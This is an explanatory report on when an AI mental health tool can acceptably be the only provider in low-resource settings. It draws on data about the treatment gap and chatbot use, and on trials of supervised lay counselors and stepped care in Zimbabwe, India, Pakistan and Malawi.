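# When an AI mental health tool is acceptable as the only provider in low-resource settings

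## What does it mean for an AI tool to be the only provider?

Mental health care is scarce in most of the world, and for a growing number of people the only help available is software. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that more than a billion people live with a mental disorder, most often anxiety or depression. According to WHO's *World mental health today* (2025), 9% of people with depression receive minimally adequate treatment, which means only a month of medication plus four visits to a doctor, or eight visits for psychotherapy. The share is 27% in high-income countries and often falls below 3% in parts of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia.

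The treatment gap usually means the share of people with a condition who receive no treatment. For depression, the gap is smaller than the remaining 91%, because some of those people get a prescription but never see the doctor again. But even in high-income countries, only a third of people with major depression receive any mental health treatment. For psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality, WHO puts treatment coverage at 71% in high-income countries and 12% in low-income ones.

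Staff numbers follow the same pattern. For WHO's *Mental Health Atlas 2024* (2025), health ministries reported how many specialized mental health workers their countries have, including psychiatrists, psychologists, mental health nurses and social workers. The table gives the median for each income group.

| Countries by income | All specialized workers per 100,000 people | Psychiatrists per 100,000 | Psychologists per 100,000 | Government spending on mental health per person (US$) |
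|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Lower-middle | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| Upper-middle | 19.3 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 2.35 |
| High | 67.2 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 65.89 |
| All | 13.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.69 |

A low-resource setting is any place, in a poor country or a rich one, where trained mental health workers are too few or too costly for most people who need them. Nearly one person in seven worldwide has a mental disorder. If that rate held everywhere, each specialized worker would have about 13,000 people to look after in the median low-income country, against roughly 210 in the median high-income one. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* (Refoua, Gigi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenya has around 100 psychiatrists for 50 million people, or one for every 500,000. For India, *ChatGPT as Therapist* (Varma, 2026) gives a conservative estimate of fewer than one per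 100,000. In the US, more than half of counties lack psychiatric services, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*.

The ministries' figures probably undercount private practitioners, and they exclude general nurses and doctors in primary care. Nine in ten of the countries that answered train primary care staff in mental health, but only 19% of countries offer psychological treatment in more than three-quarters of their primary care centers. So a district without a psychiatrist may still have a nurse who can recognize depression, but it is much less likely to have anyone who can treat it with talk therapy.

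### How trials measure depression and anxiety

Depression, anxiety disorders and related conditions are called common mental disorders, a category that excludes psychosis and bipolar disorder. They are the most likely candidates for treatment by software, partly because people can carry out some of the treatment themselves. When WHO (2026) launched a guide to psychological self-help, it described self-help as effective, particularly for depression and anxiety.

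Researchers usually track these conditions with two short questionnaires. The PHQ-9 asks how often, over the past two weeks, a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression, such as low mood or poor sleep. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 asks about seven symptoms of anxiety in the same way, and its total runs from 0 to 21. On either questionnaire, a score of 10 or more suggests at least moderate symptoms, which is a reason to look closer but not a diagnosis. The last PHQ-9 question asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, so any tool that uses the full questionnaire will eventually receive an answer that someone needs to act on.

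Because trials use different scales, researchers convert their results into effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual scores spread. Suppose 200 people enter a trial with an average PHQ-9 score of 15. Half use an AI tool for eight weeks and half go on a waiting list. At the end, the tool group averages 10, the waiting group averages 12.5, and the SD is 5. The effect size is (12.5 − 10) / 5, or 0.5 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average tool user has a better score than about 69% of the people who waited. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

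In that example, the tool group improved by five points, a full SD, but half of that improvement would have happened anyway. People tend to join trials when they feel worst, and many then recover somewhat without treatment. Comparing people only before and after treatment can therefore make the treatment look better than it is. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume, Alison Darcy, who founded the company behind the therapy chatbot Woebot, describes patients of a New Jersey health provider who used the chatbot. Their depression and anxiety fell by a whole severity category in eight weeks, but Darcy reports no untreated group, so we don't know how much of that change the chatbot caused. The type of comparison group also matters, because an effect of 0.5 SD over a waiting list is a much weaker result than 0.5 SD over a good counselor.

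### Four arrangements of software and people

The same chatbot can do a receptionist's work at a clinic or be a person's whole treatment, depending on what the people around the software do.

In a sorting arrangement, the software asks questions, estimates how serious the problem is and sends the person to a human, who provides any treatment. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) describes a chatbot that takes users through the PHQ-9 in conversation, which would suit that job. Other systems could move high-risk patients up a clinic's queue.

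In an assisting arrangement, a human counselor treats the person and the software helps the counselor. It might transcribe sessions, draft notes, handle billing or give trainees feedback. Marian Croak, another contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume, considers these uses lower-risk and says they might let therapists see more clients, though she notes that this still needs proof.

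Monitored treatment goes further by having the software conduct the treatment while staff watch and can take over. They may read transcripts, or they may receive an alert when a user mentions suicide or has worsening scores.

In unattended treatment, a person downloads the software and talks to it with no staff involved, and no one else learns whether they recover. The software may display a helpline number, but it cannot ensure that anyone answers.

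An AI tool is the sole provider when it delivers all the mental health care a person gets, with no clinician or counselor treating them. A tool that provides unattended treatment is a sole provider whenever the person has no other care. A tool that only sorts patients or assists with their care is not, because a human treats them. But a sorting tool can come close to being a sole provider if it refers people to a clinic that has no appointments. Those people then get only the software, which was not built to treat them.

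Monitored treatment is the borderline case. The software ordinarily provides all the care, and the staff member on duty may never have exchanged a word with the person receiving it, but a human steps in and becomes the provider when that person is doing badly. Whether the software counts as the only provider depends on staffing. A psychologist who reads every transcript from forty users and phones the ones who are getting worse is practically their clinician. If the same psychologist covers forty thousand users and sees only automatic alerts, the software is the only provider for most of them.

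Small amounts of human time also make the evidence harder to interpret. The WHO guide covers two self-help programs, Step-by-Step for depression and Doing What Matters in Times of Stress. Researchers tested both in randomized trials in which, according to WHO, each participant had 15 minutes of support over five weeks from a trained and supervised helper. Those trials tested the program and the helper together, so they don't show how well the program would work if a health ministry dropped the helper to save money. Similarly, a good result from a trial of an AI tool in which clinicians watched every conversation is evidence for monitored treatment, and it applies to unmonitored treatment only if the clinicians made no difference.

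Whether an AI tool is the only provider also depends as much on the user as on the product. A company may market its app as a complement to therapy, but for someone without a therapist, the app is the entire treatment. Varma describes a student in India who talks to ChatGPT most nights and has told neither her parents nor her counselor. She nominally has a human provider, but she takes most of her troubles to a general chatbot.

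### Therapy tools and general chatbots

Refoua and colleagues distinguish three kinds of product, and what we can claim about a tool depends on which kind it is. Purpose-built mental health chatbots, such as Woebot and Wysa, follow a specific therapeutic model. Clinically implemented tools run inside a health system, with appropriate validation and oversight. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, were neither designed nor validated for therapy, but the public uses them so widely that Refoua and colleagues call them a "de facto" provider.

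Many therapy chatbots are rule-based, which means they select scripted responses along a path their designers set in advance. Generative chatbots compose new text each time, as *Practitioner Perspectives on the Uses of Generative AI Chatbots* explains. A clinician can read a rule-based tool's entire script before a patient sees it, but nobody can read all of a generative chatbot's possible responses in advance, whether its maker built it for therapy or for general use.

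People in distress seem to turn to general-purpose chatbots. Of the 132 participants in the HopeBot study, recruited in the UK and China, 56 had used chatbots before, and 48 of those had used general models rather than specialized tools for emotional or mental health conversations.

How many people in low- and middle-income countries do this is uncertain. Refoua and colleagues say that robust epidemiological data do not yet exist. Researchers who surveyed 1,864 young adults in ten African and South Asian countries wrote in Stuff, a South African technology outlet, that there had until now been little evidence of how young people in such countries use AI at all. What exists is mostly online polling, and its numbers are high:

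- The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, polled about 1,058 people across 70 countries. In CIP's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, 42.8% used AI for emotional support or personal issues at least weekly. Over a year of such polling, CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* puts monthly use at two-thirds.
- In Indonesia, a digital literacy group surveyed 402 people born between 1997 and 2012. As reported by Pinandhita (2026), in *Indonesia Gen-Zers turn to AI for mental health support*, 59.4% had confided personal issues to a chatbot. Most lived in Java, and the group concedes that they may not represent the country.
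- More than half of the young respondents to an Indian survey treat AI as an emotional confidant, according to Storyboard18's *Over half of young Indians turn to AI as emotional confidants*.
- Refoua and colleagues cite a ten-market survey in which about 54% of consumers had used AI for emotional or mental well-being. It appears to be the one behind Kantar's *The rise of AI as a source of emotional support*, which reached more than 10,000 people online in April and May 2025, including in Brazil, China, India and South Africa.

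These cannot be population rates, because an online panel misses people who are offline, and only 27% of people in low-income countries were online in 2024. Microsoft estimates that 14.1% of working-age people in the Global South use AI tools for any purpose, against 24.7% in the Global North. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review in which estimates of the share of AI users who seek mental health support ranged from 3% to 70%, with 27% as the reviewers' approximation. Applying the reviewers' 27% to Microsoft's 14.1% gives about 4% of working-age people in the Global South, or well over a hundred million people. This is a rough guess, and probably low by now, since adoption keeps growing.

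Better samples exist for rich countries. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) refers to use for mental health advice and draws on a nationally representative survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries and found rates from about 20% to 59%. Users were better educated than non-users and placed themselves higher on the social ladder. If the same holds in poorer countries, the people now confiding in chatbots there are mostly not the ones with the least access to care.

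Company data can show less use than surveys do because it may count conversations rather than people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective", a category that includes emotional support, advice and companionship. Someone who asks for help with work every day and confides once a month counts as a user in a survey but adds very little to that percentage. A small share can also include many serious cases. Refoua and colleagues cite platform data showing that over a million people a week turn to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts.

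Price is part of the appeal. A 26-year-old in Pinandhita's article pays about 300,000 rupiah (US$17) a month for ChatGPT, roughly half the cost of one hour with a psychologist.

### Replacing care or filling an empty place

An AI tool can become the only provider by replacing human care or by being introduced where there was none. The fair comparison differs between these cases, even though the software may be identical. If a clinic dismisses its counselor and installs a chatbot, the chatbot has to compare well with the counselor patients would otherwise have seen. When a charity offers the same chatbot in a district where no counselor has ever worked, it has to improve on whatever people would otherwise do. Whether a weaker treatment is then acceptable is a separate moral question.

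Without the AI tool, people would often still have some help. They might see a primary care nurse or a lay counselor, someone without a mental health degree whom specialists have trained to deliver a short, structured treatment. Anyone with a smartphone and a data plan might use a general chatbot. A purpose-built tool that outperforms a waiting list in a trial could still be no better than the ChatGPT account its users already have.

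The opposite mistake is to assume that patients have care because a service officially exists. Darcy reports early data from the New Jersey provider suggesting that patients followed up with Woebot about four times as often as they completed a referral to ordinary mental health services. The figure comes from Woebot's maker, but if it is roughly right, a tool there would be replacing a service that most patients never reached.

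An AI tool can also keep a place without human providers from ever getting them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences warns that AI could displace in-person services in rural or low-resource settings, and that disadvantaged groups could end up with AI-only care while richer ones keep human therapists. The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman, writing in the same volume, expects the pressure to come from the claim that bots are cheaper and more efficient, and accepts AI only where it augments human caregivers. This displacement can happen without anyone losing a job. A ministry that spends four cents per person on mental health, the median for low-income countries, may buy the tool and never hire a counselor.

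## How well do lay counselors do, and how much depends on supervision?

A health ministry that cannot pay for psychologists may still be able to pay lay counselors. Researchers have tested this option, called task-sharing or task-shifting, in large trials since the 2000s. The counselors do work that specialists would otherwise do, and the specialists train and supervise them. Lay counselors are often the most realistic human alternative to an AI tool, so these trials provide a benchmark. If a community health worker with a few weeks of training can treat depression, perhaps software can too, but that depends on how much of the benefit came from the counselors and how much from the specialists supporting them.

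### The Friendship Bench

The best-known program has run in Harare, Zimbabwe, since 2006. A health worker employed by the city meets a patient on a wooden bench outside a clinic and works through problem-solving therapy with them. The patient lists their problems, explores them with the health worker, makes a plan, tries it, and returns to discuss how it went. *The Friendship Bench programme* (2015), the protocol for the program's main trial, describes a course of six sessions of 30 to 45 minutes over four to six weeks.

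Chibanda, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of a Primary Care-Based Psychological Intervention*, tested the program by randomizing 24 city clinics. They enrolled 573 adults who scored at least 9 out of 14 on the Shona Symptom Questionnaire (SSQ-14), a locally validated screen for common mental disorders. Most were women, the median age was 33, and 42% had HIV. Half the clinics offered the Friendship Bench, followed by an optional peer group in which patients supported one another while crocheting bags from recycled plastic. The other half provided enhanced usual care, which was the clinic's standard treatment plus information and support, and could include medication or a psychiatric referral.

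Six months later, the researchers reassessed 91% of the patients. The average SSQ-14 score was 3.8 at the Friendship Bench clinics and 8.9 at the comparison clinics. On the PHQ-9, with a cutoff of 11, 13.7% of the Friendship Bench patients had symptoms of depression, against 49.9% of the comparison patients. For roughly every three people offered the Friendship Bench, one fewer had symptoms of depression. This difference is exceptionally large, especially since the comparison patients also received some care.

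The counselors had a lot of help, starting with a protocol that kept the riskiest patients out of the trial: anyone with suicidal intent, current psychosis, dementia or intoxication, and anyone already in psychiatric care. Staff referred people they excluded for medical reasons to one of two hospitals. The 13.7% figure therefore describes only people already judged suitable for this level of care.

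Anyone who scored above 11 on the SSQ-14 also took the PHQ-9, and a PHQ-9 score of 20 or more meant immediate referral to a clinical psychologist. These patients stayed in the trial and continued with their counselor, but a psychologist or psychiatrist treated them as well. Comparison patients were referred to a psychiatric hospital only if the clinic's staff could not manage their care. For the most severely depressed patients, the trial therefore compared lay counseling plus specialist care with usual care, so some of the benefit may have come from the specialist.

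Under the protocol, the program recorded every session, and psychiatrists and psychologists used a checklist to assess fidelity, meaning how closely the counselor had followed the treatment as designed. The counselors' immediate supervisors were health promotion officers with master's degrees and two months of training in common mental disorders. They didn't sit in on sessions, but counselors could ask them for help at the clinic or phone the team. Counselors had to report suicidality or a very high score to a supervisor, who could consult psychologists and psychiatrists. Suicidal patients went straight to a hospital. If a patient missed a session and nobody could reach them by phone, the counselor and a coordinator visited their home.

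The program was much less effective in a later trial in rural Zimbabwe. *Effect of the Friendship Bench Intervention on Antiretroviral Therapy Outcomes* (2023) reports on 516 adults at 16 health facilities in Bikita who were taking HIV medication and had screened positive for common mental disorders. The researchers mainly tested whether counseling helped patients take their HIV drugs, and found no significant effect. SSQ-14 scores fell by about 1.6 points more in the Friendship Bench group at three, six and nine months, around a third of the difference in Harare. By twelve months the groups no longer differed, and PHQ-9 scores did not differ at any point.

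There are several possible reasons. The rural patients were older and all had HIV. The trial was pragmatic, meaning it tested the program under fairly ordinary conditions, and its follow-up included most of 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting clinics. Weaker supervision could also have contributed, but the trial was not designed to separate these explanations. The Harare result shows what the program can achieve in good conditions, but a ministry shouldn't plan on the same result everywhere.

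### Severe depression in Goa and new mothers in Pakistan

*The Healthy Activity Program (HAP), a lay counsellor-delivered brief psychological treatment* (Patel, Weobong and colleagues, 2017) tested lay counselors with sicker patients in Goa, India. Health assistants at ten public clinics screened almost 32,000 people, and the researchers enrolled 495 who scored above 14 on the PHQ-9. All of them received enhanced usual care, in which the clinic doctor saw the patient's screening result and had guidelines on treatment and referral. Half also received the Healthy Activity Program, six to eight sessions of behavioral activation, which helps depressed people plan and resume worthwhile activities and deal with problems that get in the way. After the first session, counselors usually went to the patient's home.

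Three months after enrolling, 64% of the counseled patients were in remission (a PHQ-9 score below 10), compared with 39% of the others. Counselors had to treat about four people to get one additional remission, and about a third of their patients were still depressed. On a second depression questionnaire, the effect size was 0.48 SD. Patients with the most severe depression benefited more than the rest.

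The program also seems to have reduced suicidal thinking. In the counseled group, 21% reported suicidal thoughts or attempts in the previous three months, against 35% of the comparison group. Suicide attempts were rare, with four in one group and three in the other. The trial had almost no exclusion criteria, so its patients resemble those a clinic would see. An AI tool that treated the same people would have to deal with suicidal thoughts routinely.

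The Goa counselors had more preparation than "lay" might suggest. They attended a three-week workshop and then treated patients as interns for six months. The eleven who met a competence standard took part in the trial. They met weekly in groups of four to six to rate a random 10% sample of their session recordings, and had individual supervision twice a month. Five local specialists trained and supervised them, with guidance from an international expert.

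Even so, 31% of patients in the program left before completing treatment, typically after one session. Their counselors were willing to visit them at home, which an app can't do.

The benefits lasted for at least a year, as Weobong, Weiss and colleagues (2017) reported in *Sustained effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of the Healthy Activity Programme*. In *Understanding the effects of a complex psychological intervention on symptoms of depression*, Seward, Vansteelandt and colleagues (2023) estimated a difference of 2.1 points on the PHQ-9 at twelve months. They also found no evidence that the extra sessions counselors offered to patients who were not improving helped, and they advise trying a different treatment with such patients. The extra sessions were not randomized, so this evidence is weaker than the main result. It is still discouraging for AI tools, which can supply unlimited extra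 sessions at almost no cost, because a person who hasn't improved may need something the tool does not provide.

The Thinking Healthy Programme in Pakistan achieved large effects with much lighter supervision. *Optimizing psychotherapies for perinatal depressive symptom dimensions by strengthening social support networks* describes the trial, which Atif Rahman and colleagues ran in two rural subdistricts of Rawalpindi between 2005 and 2007 and published in 2008. The patients were women in the third trimester of pregnancy whom psychiatrists had diagnosed with depression. Lady Health Workers, who already provided maternal and child care in these communities, gave them a simplified form of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to recognize and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The researchers assigned women by area rather than individually, with 463 in the program and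 440 in usual care.

The health workers offered each woman 16 sessions at home, from late pregnancy until a year after the birth. According to *Mother-to-mother therapy in India and Pakistan*, the program more than halved the rate of depression relative to the comparison group. The women also had less disability, and the effects were still there at the 12-month follow-up. The health workers had three days of training, then monthly refreshers and group supervision.

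That is a small fraction of the preparation in Goa, and the results look at least as good. So the trials don't show a simple relationship between hours of supervision and benefit to patients. But the Lady Health Workers were experienced members of primary care teams that included doctors, so they already had much of the structure that the Goa researchers had to build.

### The average across trials

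Famous trials tend to have the best results, so an average across trials is a better guide to what lay counselors can usually do. Karyotaki, Araya and colleagues, in *Association of Task-Shared Psychological Interventions With Depression Outcomes* (2022), obtained the original data on 4,145 patients from 11 of the 13 eligible trials in low- and middle-income countries. With each patient's data, they could define outcomes consistently instead of averaging the trials' published results. The pooled data include the Goa and Thinking Healthy trials but not the Harare trial.

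The average effect of lay counseling was 0.32 SD. In the counseled groups, 75.4% of patients responded, meaning their symptoms fell by at least half, compared with 59% in the comparison groups. Remission, meaning few or no remaining symptoms, occurred in 69% of counseled patients and 54.3% of the comparison groups. Of every hundred people counseled, then, about 54 would have recovered anyway, and about 15 more recovered because of the counseling. A 54% recovery rate among a chatbot's depressed users would only match the rate among patients in these trials who had no lay counseling.

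Results also vary a lot around the average. Karyotaki and colleagues attribute 74% of the variation in the trials' results to real differences between the trials rather than chance. They estimate that the effect in a new trial would probably fall between −0.12 and 0.76 SD, so a new program could be useless or more than twice as good as the average. In a 2019 trial in India, for instance, treatment of depressed pregnant women by peers had an effect of only 0.12 SD. In the pooled data, patients with psychomotor symptoms (agitation or unusually slow movement) benefited more, but age, sex, education and initial severity made no clear difference, which leaves little basis for choosing whom to treat.

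*Psychotherapy for adult depression in low- and middle-income countries* (Tong, Miguel and colleagues, 2023) is a broader analysis that pooled 105 trials from outside North America, Europe and Australia and found a much larger average effect, 1.10 SD. Much of that seems to come from weak studies. The average was 0.69 SD in the trials with a low risk of bias, and 0.60 SD across all the trials after correction for publication bias, the tendency for disappointing results to go unpublished. Almost a quarter of the trials took place in high-income countries, and many of the therapists may have been professionals, so 0.32 SD remains the better estimate for lay counselors in poorer countries.

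Neither analysis covers people who use a program by themselves, which is the closest equivalent to an unattended chatbot, so their averages don't show how well such a chatbot would work. Karyotaki and colleagues excluded self-help and telephone treatment because the format is different. Tong and colleagues included self-help only if it came with guidance, because earlier research had found significantly smaller effects without it.

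### What supervisors do

Supervision means that someone more experienced regularly reviews a counselor's sessions and cases. Murray, Dorsey and colleagues (2011), in *Building capacity in mental health interventions in low resource countries*, describe the "apprenticeship model" they used with more than 100 lay counselors in 12 countries. Outside experts train local supervisors, who coach the counselors. In the initial course, trainees spend about twice as long on coached role-play as on lectures. Ideally within a week or two, they begin meeting in practice groups under their supervisor, who talks to one of the experts every week. The counselors then take on a few patients under close supervision, and more as their skills improve. Over time the local supervisors take over from the outside experts.

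The model is a response to what Murray and colleagues call "train and hope", a short course with little or no support afterwards. Research suggests that such courses may add to therapists' knowledge but don't change how they practice, even when the therapists are specialists. Most of that research comes from the United States and other Western countries.

*Supervision of Task-Shared Mental Health Care in Low-Resource Settings* (Kemp, Petersen and colleagues, 2019) cites a review in which only about half the trials of lay counselors gave any details of their supervision. Those that did held it in person, mostly every week and more often in groups than individually, and specialists usually led it. A ministry that wants to copy a successful program may therefore be unable to find out how its supervision worked.

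Since specialists are scarce, some programs have counselors supervise each other. The Goa trial suggests that peers can judge quality reasonably well. Patel and colleagues report that, on the same scale, peers gave an average score of 2.58, expert supervisors 2.55 and an independent expert 2.76. Peer supervision may also make it easier for counselors to speak up. People who ran such programs told Kemp and colleagues that counselors are often too intimidated to do so in front of a specialist, who tends to come from a higher social class. But specialists still oversaw the Goa counselors, so we can't tell from the trial whether peers could manage on their own.

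Programs also rate counselors' competence on standard scales such as ENACT (Enhancing Assessment of Common Therapeutic Factors), which covers basic skills that most talking treatments require. *Examining the evidence for best practice guidelines in supportive supervision* (Abujaber, Vallières and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in Pakistan in which researchers used ENACT to compare health workers under conventional and technology-assisted training and supervision. A good score is evidence that a counselor can carry out the treatment, but it doesn't show that patients get better, and the same will be true of an AI tool that scores well on a test of counseling skills.

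### How much of this comes from experiments?

Kemp and colleagues say that the effectiveness of supervision compared with no supervision "remains unclear and understudied", although almost everyone in the field considers it essential. Nobody has established how often supervision should happen, though some evidence suggests that its quality matters more than its frequency. Abujaber and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of lay health workers in humanitarian emergencies and found that none directly compared types of supervision, and only one looked at a training program with and without supervision.

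Newer research has not filled the gap. *Training and supervision of lay mental health workers in community-based interventions* (Kasujja, Asiimwe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies from East Africa and concluded that supervision still lacks common standards. Training in those studies ranged from eight hours to several weeks or an extended apprenticeship. Experiments on supervision may be rare partly because few ethics committees would let lay counselors treat depressed patients unsupervised. As a result, most of the case for supervision comes from the experience of people who designed and ran it and had good reasons to believe in it.

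Accounts of what happens when supervision lapses are fairly consistent. Kemp and colleagues cite research in which programs without continuing supervision had low fidelity and less competent clinicians, and warn that even established programs can decline significantly within two years. They also interviewed 16 people, mostly researchers, with experience of lay mental health care. In the interviewees' projects, supervision often depended on a foreign academic or a temporary grant, and one interviewee said that in the long run "things fall apart to a certain degree". Some teams planned monthly visits to their counselors but found the travel impossible. Local specialists often had neither the time nor the training to supervise.

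Supervision may also be of little use even where it is formally in place. Abujaber and colleagues mention a study in Ghana in which fewer than 15% of lay health workers felt they could rely on their supervisors.

The Friendship Bench now faces this problem on a national scale. The organization of the same name that runs it describes the program as embedded across Zimbabwe and is handing it over to the government in stages. In Happier Lives Institute's *Community mental health in Zimbabwe*, Friendship Bench acknowledges that lay workers may be unable to manage complex or severe conditions, and calls strong supervision and referral systems essential. The government will have to pay for those systems as well when it takes over the program.

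### Four visits a year in Malawi

The closest thing to an experiment on supervising lay counselors is a trial in ten Malawian clinics for chronic diseases such as diabetes, analyzed in *Implementation strategies to build mental health-care capacity in Malawi* (Yanguela, Pence and colleagues, 2024). All ten clinics began screening patients for depression. The protocol recommended Friendship Bench counseling for people with mild symptoms and antidepressants for those with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, though staff could use their own judgment.

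Each clinic had an internal champion, a nurse or clinical officer who supervised the counselors, kept the records and made sure the clinic had antidepressants. The researchers randomly chose five of the clinics to have outside supervision as well. Every three months, a team that included health ministry officials and a Friendship Bench trainer visited these clinics. According to *Ingredients for success*, the team talked with staff about problems, observed services, audited paperwork and made recommendations to the champion and the clinic's managers.

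The table shows how many patients reached remission, which here means a PHQ-9 score below 5. The costs are estimates for the first year of a program in 14 districts.

| Arrangement | Remission at 3 months | Remission at 12 months | First-year cost (US$) | Cost per additional remission at 3 months (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champion plus outside supervision | 55% | 68% | 145,255 | 119 |
| Champion only | 36% | 45% | 134,867 | 223 |
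| No program (estimated from other studies) | 17% | 53% | 0 | – |

Outside supervision would add only about 8% to the cost of the program, and Yanguela and colleagues estimate that it would produce about 640 more remissions at three months, at roughly $16 each. Without it, the program does not seem to have had a lasting effect, since after a year patients at the champion-only clinics were no more likely to be in remission than the researchers would have expected with no program.

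There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. The trial had only five clinics on each side and no untreated group, so the estimates for untreated patients come from international studies. Many patients were eligible for antidepressants, and the visits may have helped by improving prescribing rather than counseling. Because every clinic had a champion, the trial compared more supervision with less and doesn't show what happens with none. Still, a 23-point difference in remission after a year is striking when the added supervision was a few visits a year from outsiders who mostly looked at records and talked to staff.

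The trial also shows that people don't always follow safety rules. Every patient who reported suicidal thoughts on the last PHQ-9 question was supposed to have a suicide assessment, but some never had one. It would therefore be unfair to compare an AI tool's failures with a human service that always follows its protocol.

### What the precedent is worth for an AI tool

The trials help the case for AI in one way, by showing that a provider doesn't need a mental health degree to treat depression effectively and that a short treatment that follows a manual can work even for people with severe symptoms. It would be inconsistent to accept a lay counselor on this evidence but reject an AI tool simply because it isn't a psychologist.

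In Harare, Goa and Pakistan, researchers tested lay counselors together with their training and supervision, and in Harare also with strict rules about whom they could treat. We don't know how well the same counselors would have done alone. So none of these trials supports the argument, often made, that an AI tool can do without supervision because lay counselors do without degrees. An unattended chatbot might follow the same manual, but it would lack the supervision those counselors had.

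I think scripted chatbots may need somewhat less supervision than lay counselors, because one careful review of the script could replace many reviews of individual sessions. A developer could also argue that supervision mainly corrects human weaknesses, and that a chatbot with a fixed script doesn't forget its training, drift from the manual or burn out. This argument is less convincing for generative chatbots, because nobody can check their responses in advance.

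More importantly, supervisors protect patients from problems that aren't the counselor's fault. In Harare, a PHQ-9 score of 20 led to a referral however well the counselor was doing. Software can add up a PHQ-9 score as reliably as any person, but the referral rule only helped because there was a psychologist to refer people to. Similarly, someone has to notice when patients disappear after one session or are still depressed after completing treatment, and have something else to offer them. An AI tool that followed its script perfectly would still need equivalent oversight.

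Where a ministry could realistically pay for supervised lay counselors, the benchmark for an AI tool is the trials' average effect of about 0.32 SD over usual care, which was often enhanced. The Goa program cost 66 international dollars (adjusted for local prices) per patient. That is expensive for a ministry that spends a few cents per person on mental health, but far less than providing a psychologist for everyone. Where lay counselors would have little real supervision, the benchmark is lower, and the champion-only clinics in Malawi may be a fairer comparison than those in Harare.

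A tool could come closer to the precedent by copying the arrangements in Harare. It would have to screen out people it shouldn't treat, have clinicians review its conversations, and refer patients with high scores to a psychologist who is available to see them. Its treatment would then be monitored, and it would no longer be the only provider for the patients at greatest risk.

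## Does stepped care work if there is no next step?

The Harare counselors' rule of sending patients with very high scores to a psychologist is a simple form of stepped care. In stepped care, most people start on the least intensive treatment likely to work, and those who don't improve move to a more intensive one. An AI tool seems well suited to the lowest step because it is cheap and has no waiting list. It also doesn't need to help everyone if the people it doesn't help can move up, but in a low-resource setting there may be no more intensive treatment available.

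### How stepped care works

Stepped care begins with an assessment, usually a questionnaire and some questions about risk. Most people then enter the lowest step, such as education about their symptoms or a self-help program. People with severe symptoms go directly to counseling, medication or a specialist. After a fixed time, someone repeats the questionnaire, and a rule set in advance determines who moves up.

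Suppose a clinic moves patients to more intensive care if they still score 10 or more on the PHQ-9 after six weeks. A woman who scores 13 starts a self-help program, while a man who scores 22 sees a doctor that week. If the woman scores 11 six weeks later, she begins sessions with a counselor. If she scores 7, her treatment ends and the counselor can see someone else.

Nobody can reliably predict who will recover with self-help alone. Stepped care doesn't depend on this prediction, because people are reassessed after the first step and those who need more treatment can be identified then. Someone who starts with too little treatment loses a few weeks if the next step is available.

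### The MANAS trial in Goa

MANAS, a large trial in Goa, tested stepped care in 12 government clinics and 12 private ones. *Improving the outcomes of primary care attenders with common mental disorders* (Patel, Kirkwood and colleagues, 2008) describes the protocol, which randomly assigned half the clinics of each type to stepped care. At every clinic, a health assistant screened adult patients with a 12-question form before they saw the doctor. The stepped-care clinics also had a psychiatrist who visited about once a month and a health counselor, who was a local graduate with two months of training and no medical background.

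| Step | Who entered it | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone who screened positive | Education about their symptoms, simple ways to relieve them, and a follow-up appointment within two weeks |
| 2 | People who were severely ill at the start or still unwell at follow-up | An antidepressant, or interpersonal therapy if they didn't want medication |
| 3 | People still unwell after step 2, or not keeping to treatment | An antidepressant and interpersonal therapy |
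| 4 | People still unwell after step 3, and anyone with suicidal thoughts at any time | Referral to the psychiatrist, while other treatment continued |

The counselor offered at least six sessions of interpersonal therapy, which deals with problems such as grief and disputes. The comparison clinics had no counselor or stepped care, but their doctors received the screening results and could treat patients as they chose. The government clinics in both groups had a free supply of fluoxetine, a cheap antidepressant.

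Patel, Weiss and colleagues (2010) reported in *Effectiveness of an intervention led by lay health counsellors* that 65% of stepped-care patients with a confirmed disorder had recovered after six months, compared with 52.9% of the comparison patients. The whole benefit came from the government clinics, where 65.9% recovered with stepped care and 42.5% without it. In the private clinics, 64.1% recovered with stepped care and 65.9% without it. Because each group had only six government clinics, the size of the benefit is uncertain, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to more than double the chance of recovery.

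Patients in the private comparison clinics did as well as anyone in the trial, apparently because their doctors were already doing much of a counselor's job. Shinde, Andrew and colleagues (2013) interviewed 115 patients for *The impact of a lay counselor led collaborative care intervention*. At the government clinics, the most common complaint was that doctors didn't listen. Of the patients there who had a counselor, 81% found talking to her helpful, compared with only half at the private clinics. Private patients often described a doctor who had known their family for years. According to *The integration of the treatment for common mental disorders in primary care*, patients at the government clinics had little privacy and might see a different doctor each time. Few private doctors agreed to join the trial, so the ones who did may also have been unusually committed.

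This suggests that an added first step helps most where existing care is thin, which is also where an AI tool is most likely to be the only provider. Nearly all the stepped-care patients accepted the education in step 1, but few took up interpersonal therapy, so the lightest treatment may have produced much of the benefit. But the trial did not test step 1 by itself, and a person delivered the education. She also wrote to patients or visited them at home, helped them keep taking their medication and arranged the next step.

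The government comparison clinics suggest what happens when a service identifies people with depression and anxiety but has no organized way to treat them. Their doctors knew which patients had screened positive and could prescribe free antidepressants, but fewer than half of those patients recovered.

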